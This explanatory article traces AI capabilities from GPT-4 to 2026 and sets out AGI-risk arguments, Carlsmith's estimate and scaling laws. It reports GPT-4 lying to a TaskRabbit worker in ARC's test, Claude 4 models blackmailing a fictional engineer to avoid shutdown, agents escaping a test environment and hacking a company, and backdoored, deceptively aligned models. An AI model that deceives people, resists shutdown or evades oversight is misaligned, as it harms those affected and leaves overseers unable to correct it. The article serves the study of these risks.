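# Expected AI capabilities over the next five to ten years, and why AGI-risk researchers focus on them rather than on GPT-4-era systems

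## What could GPT-4-era systems do, and what came after them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though there is no agreed exact definition. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026, defines AGI as a system that is better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, but elsewhere uses the term for AI that can do most remote work. A looser definition makes the expected date earlier, so a forecast of AGI means little unless we know which definition it uses.

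AGI-risk researchers study how AI near or above human ability could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because people can no longer correct or stop it. They include professors such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, some employees of AI companies, and staff at non-profits such as METR, which tests how much AI systems can do without human help. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

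AGI-risk researchers argue mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. They usually compare these systems with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In the GPT-4 era, from roughly 2023 to mid-2024, language models answered prompts well but could not carry out long tasks alone.

### How developers make a chatbot

A language model is a neural network that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of internet text through the network, compare each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The network learns some French grammar and organic chemistry without anyone programming them in, because both help it predict text.

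A network that has only been pretrained just continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question. So developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. For GPT-4, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on human raters' judgements of which outputs are most useful.

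Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart, and somebody has to write a harder one.

### GPT-4 at its release

GPT-4 accepted text and images and produced text. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and disclosed neither its size nor the amount of computing that went into it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did give a long list of test results, next to those of its predecessor GPT-3.5:

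| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 298/400, about 90th percentile | 213/400, about 10th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | 169/170, about 99th | 154/170, about 63rd |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| LeetCode, hard programming problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th percentile | below 5th |
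| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30/150 | 36/150 |

GPT-4's best-known result is on the bar exam, where it scored in the top tenth of candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. It did badly on contest problems, where wide reading helps less, and scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10.

Some of GPT-4's exam success could have come from memory. OpenAI looked for exam questions in the training data, rescored each exam without them and reported the lower score, but outsiders could not repeat the check because they did not have the exam sets. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports a small independent test in which researchers copied GPT-4's answers onto an exam sheet. GPT-4 earned 24 out of 40 points, level with the average student and 3.5 points above GPT-3.5. One exam is limited evidence, but it suggests that the improvement was real,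 though less impressive than the bar exam percentile implied.

### Where it broke down

OpenAI published a list of GPT-4's weaknesses alongside its scores, a practice that *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits with influencing the rest of the industry. GPT-4 confidently stated falsehoods, known as hallucinations. It could take in only a limited amount of text at once, had little information about events after September 2021, and did not learn from experience. It also did not double-check its work when a mistake was likely.

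Outside researchers soon measured the failures that matter most for long tasks. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew longer. They attributed this partly to models learning surface patterns instead of the procedure. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get that digit right without being able to multiply. When the researchers trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples, it became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones.

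The other part was compounding error. In the simplest case, a task has *n* independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the success rate on a 20-step task from about 12% to about 82%. Small gains in per-step reliability can therefore make a useless system useful quite suddenly.

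That formula is too pessimistic for a worker who notices and fixes mistakes, but GPT-4 was poor at this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had it solve 200 grade-school mathematics problems, review its own answers and try again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. It rose, to 97.5%, only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process at a correct answer, which can't be done without the key. The drop amounts to 13 answers, so its exact size means little, but every model they tested lost accuracy in the same way and could not reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

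GPT-4 was worse at planning. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, with each action possible when its turn comes. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on standard puzzles from automated planning, including Blocksworld, where the task is to restack three to five coloured blocks in a given order. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems, or 34%. Its average across all the puzzle types was about 12%. People did much better on the block puzzles.

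Then the researchers renamed the actions and objects. Renaming doesn't change the logic or affect a conventional planning program, but GPT-4's score fell to 26 out of 600 with misleading names and 12 with random ones. The drop is hard to explain if the model was working the puzzles out. Its plans were still somewhat useful as rough drafts, because a conventional planner could repair them with less searching than it needed to build a plan from nothing.

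### The ARC Evals test

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could replicate and sustain itself without help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. In the system card, the safety document published with the release, OpenAI reported that the model was "ineffective" at all of this.

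In one well-known episode from the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples in the system card to illustrate particular concerns, so the episode shows that such an output was possible but not how common it was.

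The finding was tentative because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and tests of the final version.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published a fuller account that December in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They built four agents, three on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's model Claude, and set them 12 tasks that they considered easier than surviving unaided on the internet. All four agents found a password in a file system. One or two agents completed each of three other tasks, which were placing a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the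 remaining eight, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a rented server. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded.

How the agents failed is more informative than how many tasks they failed. In one run of more than a hundred actions, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a consenting student's Harvard password with a phishing email. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the login page, and ended by repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. Other agents made up names and email addresses, or blamed their login details for problems caused by a bug in their code. The Claude agent had to make sure that its own program always restarted, but it issued a command that would have killed the program had it been running on that machine. Whenever a model refused a step, the human overseers rewrote the refusal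 and let the run continue, so refusals do not explain these results.

Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get these models close to self-replicating. They warned that this might not hold for the next generation, such as a model with 100 times the effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms). The release version of GPT-4 had completed a few tasks that an earlier version had not, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it only to be more helpful and less harmful.

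### A line drawn at GPT-4

GPT-4 also became a reference point in political debate on 22 March 2023, eight days after its release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, among the signatories. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

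The signatories wanted the labs to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, audited by independent outside experts, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". They wanted developers to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4. They were worried about successors whose abilities no one could predict. Some critics replied that this focus on future systems drew attention away from harms AI was already doing. The labs did not stop training models.

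### Reasoning models and agents

Pretraining runs went on growing after GPT-4, but two other developments bear more directly on its failures.

One was the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train it with a different kind of reinforcement learning, which doesn't use raters' preferences. They pose a problem with a checkable answer, let the model write a chain of steps, and reinforce the chains that end correctly. OpenAI's o1, from autumn 2024, was an early example. GPT-4 had scored slightly above chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer and others cannot, even with a search engine. 80,000 Hours puts o1 at 70%, about equal to the experts. Models trained this way also began to backtrack and try another approach after a wrong turn, without being programmed to. Dziri and colleagues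 had suspected that models of GPT-4's type might be inherently limited at complex multi-step problems "out-of-the-box", but this further training made models better at such problems.

Planning improved more gradually. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) found that o1 outperformed GPT-4 on some tasks but still made many errors. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved 63% of the problems. GPT-4's 12% average came from different puzzles, so the comparison is rough.

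The other development was the agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory. It drafts a plan, takes an action such as running code, reads the result, revises the plan and continues until it reaches the goal or gives up. ARC's test programs were crude agents. Better ones needed a more reliable model. By early 2026, many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful.

By December 2026 GPT-4 was far behind the best models. It could do software tasks that take a human expert a few minutes, whereas the best models of September 2026 could complete tasks that would take one more than 16 hours about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours. Also in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark its makers had designed to stay beyond the reach of AI, and in October AI systems solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. ARC's agent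 had failed to sign up for web hosting, but in 2026 a large team of agents broke out of its test environment and hacked a real company. But at an 80% success rate the best models could manage tasks of only about three hours, and they remained weaker at messy work with no clear test of success.

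## Why do AGI-risk researchers look past GPT-4-era systems?

AGI-risk researchers mostly accept that GPT-4 could not have escaped its developers' control. They worry about what happens if companies keep making systems more capable while training them in roughly the same way. Their argument has several premises, and people who reject the conclusion usually reject one or two of them.

Two papers set out the argument compactly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) ties each step to how developers train language models, and a later version adds small tests of GPT-4. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023, published in *Science* in May 2024) makes a broader case for technical research and regulation. Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, so they are not independent.

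### Companies are trying to match or exceed people

Bengio and colleagues started from AI companies' goal of building a generalist system that matches or exceeds people in most cognitive work. Investment in training the best models was tripling every year, and the technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Bengio and colleagues also saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. Programs had already surpassed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and software can run in millions of copies.

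They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that such systems would arrive "within the current decade or the next". That window is wide, and this premise depends on forecasting more than any other does. It has become easier to believe since 2023, given what the best models of December 2026 can do.

### Training rewards behaviour and leaves the aim open

Developers train a neural network by rewarding its outputs, not by specifying its goals directly. Training strengthens whatever inside the network produced the rewarded outputs, which can lead to misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

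Sometimes the reward is at fault. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, people watched a robotic claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and it got the reward because this looked like grabbing.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting every key worked well. When the researchers made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent still collected keys it had no use for, and did so very competently. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from incompetence because improving a system's understanding of the world doesn't correct the goal and makes the system better at pursuing it.

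Training selects for behaviour that scores well, whatever aim lies behind it, so a very capable system might know what its developers meant and still pursue something else. Ngo and colleagues concede that a system could learn good aims alongside bad ones and that, with luck, the good ones would prevent serious misbehaviour. But they doubt that this would keep working, because the system could find loopholes in the good aims. For example, if a system aims both to be honest and to make money, and can come up with a huge number of ways to make money, some of those ways will probably count as honest by its standard but dishonest by ours.

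The weakest part of this premise is the idea that a network has aims at all. Ngo and colleagues said it was an open question how far networks of the time planned towards goals, and relied only on the prediction that networks would do so more over time. The rise of AI agents since then supports their prediction about planning, but a model can spend a day carrying out a user's plan without having any lasting aims of its own.

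### People have to judge work they cannot check

RLHF uses raters' approval as a proxy for what the developers want. This works as long as raters can tell good work from bad. That is harder with a long report, or a large program that may hide a security flaw, and harder still when the system knows more than the rater. Raters then reward work that looks right, whether or not it is. If they catch and penalise some misbehaviour, training discourages what they catch but also favours any misbehaviour subtle enough to get past them.

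A system that can work out when someone is checking makes this worse. Ngo and colleagues use the term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as how developers trained it and what its supervisors look for. The term refers to a testable skill and doesn't imply consciousness. GPT-4 already had some situational awareness. It correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training, and it made no mistakes when judging whether news articles could have been in its pretraining data.

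Reasoning models can be trained in mathematics and much of programming without raters, because their answers can be checked automatically. Political advice can't be checked this way, so people or other models still have to judge it.

Supervisors might instead look inside the network. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes work by Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that partly understanding individual neurons would not guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could have another role in combination with others. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, describes how Nanda's team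 has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems on which it can measure progress.

### A system with the wrong aims would have reason to resist correction

If a system does plan towards a long-term goal that nobody intended, then almost whatever the goal is, the system will achieve more of it by staying switched on, having money and computing power, and keeping its goals unchanged. Stuart Russell illustrates the need to stay switched on with the line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general pattern instrumental convergence.

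Ngo and colleagues cite a formal version by Turner and others. They define the "power" of a state as, roughly, the most reward an agent could expect to collect starting from that state, averaged over a wide range of possible reward functions. A switched-off agent can't do anything, so being off is a low-power state. Turner and others proved that in a wide class of environments, optimal behaviour for a randomly drawn reward function tends to lead towards high-power states. Developers don't draw reward functions at random, and trained networks are not optimal, though later work extended the result to some less-than-optimal agents. The theorem is a reason to look for this tendency, but it doesn't show that any particular model has it.

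The same logic applies during training. Suppose a model has come to plan towards a goal that differs from the reward its developers train on. If it considers only the next step, it takes the action that favours its goal, scores badly, and further training changes it. If it plans over a long period, it can act to earn the reward throughout training, because a high score makes developers more likely to deploy it and makes training less likely to alter its goal. After deployment, it can switch to pursuing that goal. Until then, its developers see the same behaviour they would see from a well-aligned model.

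Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which Hubinger and others trained models to behave well during training and badly once the date indicated that they were in use. The bad behaviour often survived safety training. This suggests that deceptive behaviour can persist once it exists, but because the researchers trained it in, they learned little about how often it would arise on its own.

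A system with a reason to resist correction can do harm only if it also has the means to resist. Bengio and colleagues expected future systems to gain those means through ordinary progress in hacking, persuasion and planning. A system with those skills could earn money, win over influential people, plant security flaws in the code it writes for others, or copy itself across servers like a computer worm. They added that a system might not need to seize control, because people may hand it over. If AI becomes cheaper and faster than human workers, companies and armed forces that insist on checking its decisions will lose out to rivals that don't.

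### Some failures would be permanent, and preparation is slow

Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by fixing the causes of accidents. That fails if the accident is a loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct or stop the systems. Bengio and colleagues thought this could end in human extinction. They concluded that society has to prepare before the danger is visible, because the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation".

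These researchers said preparation had barely started. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and the researchers asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Some of the technical problems might need breakthroughs that nobody can schedule, and regulators need expertise and legal powers that take years to build up.

Companies have trouble gaining this time on their own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Chief executive Dario Amodei called this a substantial delay in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

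But governments that act early may have to rely on weak evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but a rule written too early could burden harmless uses or guard against the wrong thing. The evidence is also getting harder to collect. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models can now alter their behaviour depending on the context, which makes safety tests harder to trust.

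As a partial solution, Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments write rules now that take effect only when AI reaches set levels of ability. The requirements would relax if progress slowed. This makes early preparation less burdensome, but it depends on tests that can reliably detect when a system has reached those levels.

### Where GPT-4 breaks the argument

One premise, that training does not reliably fix a model's behaviour, was already true of GPT-4. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, and Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how the chatbot told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife.

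GPT-4 lacked the conditions that would have made such behaviour dangerous. It could not do long tasks well enough to replace people, and people could check most of what it wrote. Each conversation started afresh by default, so it had no lasting project to protect. It also lacked the means to resist anyone, as the ARC test had indicated. Its developers could correct it. In February 2024, users found a prompt that made Microsoft's chatbot demand worship and threaten them with death, and the company patched the problem within days.

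AGI-risk researchers were not much reassured that GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, because minor failures that a company can fix in days are weak evidence about systems that might stop the company from fixing them. They also doubted that AI systems would stay as passive as GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues described GPT-4 as non-autonomous but noted that people had quickly adapted it to browse the web, use software tools, and design and carry out chemistry experiments.

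### Misuse does not require misalignment

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Misuse can cause a catastrophe with only a system that has a dangerous skill, a person who wants to use it, and safeguards that fail. Bengio and colleagues say the results could include large-scale crime and terrorism, as well as pervasive surveillance and automated warfare by a few powerful actors. Malicious people could also deliberately give an autonomous system harmful goals, which could lead to loss of control.

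This argument doesn't apply to GPT-4 either, but only because GPT-4 isn't capable enough. The risk depends on how much a system adds to what someone could already do with a search engine and some patience. A chatbot that restates a textbook adds little, while an agent that can find and exploit a new software flaw, or help a beginner through the practical steps of making a pathogen, adds a lot.

The remedies also differ. Better alignment helps prevent misuse if it makes a model refuse dangerous requests, but a model that is only more obedient is easier to misuse. Stopping misuse also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself. Bengio and colleagues expected AI to become part of those defences, which would require AI that people can trust.

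### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of one version of the misalignment argument. He deliberately relied less than some earlier writers on a very sudden jump in AI ability, self-improving AI, or one actor dominating the world.

The estimate concerns systems that can plan, understand their own situation, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, military strategy and persuasion as examples. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

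| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 0.65 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to deploy | 0.40 | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 14% |
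| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 5.1% |

The total is about 5% by 2070. Many people would now put the first number much higher, since 2070 is later than most current forecasts of AGI. Setting it to 1 gives 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 7.9%. Someone who was certain that the technology would arrive in time, but otherwise agreed with Carlsmith, would still think catastrophe was unlikely. The two values of 0.40, for the difficulty of alignment and the failure of later correction, matter more, because doubling both would quadruple the total.

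In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. Earlier arrival can't account for the whole increase, because even setting the probability of the timing premise to 1 would raise the estimate only to 7.9%. The probability of at least one other premise must have risen too. For example, with timing at 1, raising the probability that alignment is difficult from 0.40 to 0.51 would bring the estimate above 10%.

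These figures are one person's judgements, and multiplying them doesn't make them more accurate. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while six at 50% give 1.6%, and it's hard to tell from the evidence which is closer to the truth. Breaking an argument into many steps can also make the result misleadingly low if people forget that each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. If alignment has proved very hard and AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, further failures are more likely than they seem today. The calculation is most useful for finding where two people disagree.

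### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They describe current AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one. A normal technology can still be important in their sense of the term, which includes electricity and the internet.

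The prediction rests on how technologies spread. In slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations adapt to those products. He stresses that a model's test results don't show whether a product built on it is useful. On this view, a company could have a highly capable model for years before hospitals or power grids depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to perform well in low-stakes work before anyone trusted it with important decisions, so a badly flawed one would fail early.

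In Carlsmith's terms, this mainly lowers the probability that people deploy dangerous systems widely and the probability that a failure grows too large to correct. Halving both would cut the estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strong when applied to employment and economic growth. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it also argues that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies, especially if they are gradual only at first. Slow adoption also gives less protection against some of the routes to catastrophe that researchers fear. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training, and criminals can use AI without going through a procurement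 process.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether low-stakes trials would reveal a dangerous system. Trials catch incompetent systems and those whose faults show up everywhere, but not a deceptively aligned system, which performs well because it is being tested. How much protection trials offer therefore depends on how likely deceptive alignment is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That is a fair objection to a ban or a permanent pause, but it is weaker against better security or monitoring, which would be worth having in either case.

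### Can anyone study systems that do not exist?

Another objection is that research on future AI is guesswork, because the AI of 2035 may work so differently from today's that studying current systems won't help in designing useful safety rules for it. Ngo and colleagues agreed that reasoning about things nobody has cleanly observed calls for caution, but they thought it necessary because new abilities can appear with little warning and AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

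Researchers can now give a better answer because they can test parts of the argument on current models. If training does not reliably determine a system's aims, good behaviour in the situations developers train on will often fail to carry over to different ones. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved well in ordinary chat but sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

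In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model worked as an agent with tools. They think the model treated the unfamiliar setting as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

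The researchers then tried to fix the problem, first by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations very similar to the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons, based on its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But the models trained on near-copies of the tests did not improve on separate audits, so their lower test scores partly hid the problem.

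Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a less direct method, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best result of the direct training with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning did not undo the gains.

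Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed how little the examples may determine by themselves. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes how they trained two identical models on the same statements of cheese preferences. They had first trained one model on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. The same method reduced harmful behaviour under threat of shutdown from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another, though the researchers had not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

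OpenAI also found that good behaviour can extend beyond the areas a model was trained on. A small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on 44 of 53 benchmarks, many of them in areas the training had not covered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*.

Bad behaviour is just as hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and others trained a model to write insecure code, and it began praising Hitler and giving dangerous advice. In August 2026 Qi and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, which encouraged cheating. It hacked enthusiastically, but still refused to help with terrorism unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

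Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, does not find the overall record encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their reasoning harder to monitor. Lindsey's view of alignment training is compatible with Kutasov's results, because some training carries over remarkably well, but researchers usually have to run the experiment to find out which.

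The premise therefore still holds, but in a weaker form than many people gave it in 2022. Developers can train good behaviour that extends well beyond the training examples, which makes the problem look more tractable than the box-and-key experiment suggests. But they can't yet do this reliably, or be sure when they have succeeded. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and that more capable models get better at spotting artificial ones. OpenAI's researchers had expected models to behave better when they recognised a test, but the models most prone to reasoning about being tested respected warnings more often in real use.

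Researchers also don't know how far results on current models extend to stronger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to find fixes for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and the best fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and the agents did not work on the harder problem of supervising a system whose work people can't check.

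In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could really succeed in going rogue there. Developers can safely train and test an AI only where it could not succeed, and Carlsmith describes a gap that testing may be unable to close, because they have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs. GPT-4 had hardly any dangerous inputs, so this hope was never tested. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

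## How do researchers turn growth in computing into a forecast?

How seriously to take worries about later systems depends partly on how soon those systems will arrive. Forecasters can't test future models, so they usually start with the amount of computing used in training, which they can measure. They project its growth, use a fitted formula to estimate how much this will lower prediction error, and then judge what a model with that error could do. The formulas have held up fairly well, but the judgements about abilities are much less reliable.

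### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data, and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The formula describes a pattern in past data that may not continue.

Researchers call the error the "loss". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

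In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute, as long as the other inputs weren't limiting performance. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, whether the model was small or large. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered. A company could therefore train some small models, fit a line to their losses, and roughly estimate the loss of a larger one.

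Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using 10 times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU by more than 7 points.

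Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's training schedule, which made training on small amounts of data look less effective than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to two other choices Kaplan made, leaving some parameters out of the count and using small models. Making the same two choices with Chinchilla's formula gives an answer close to Kaplan's.

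Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

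Those values were off as well. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a chart in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the results had made the fit worse. Besiroglu and colleagues instead estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These values imply that the best use of a computing budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

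The corrected formula makes the diminishing returns easy to see. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model 10 times larger with 10 times the data needs 100 times the compute:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.63 | |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.17 | 0.45 |
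| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.85 | 0.04 |

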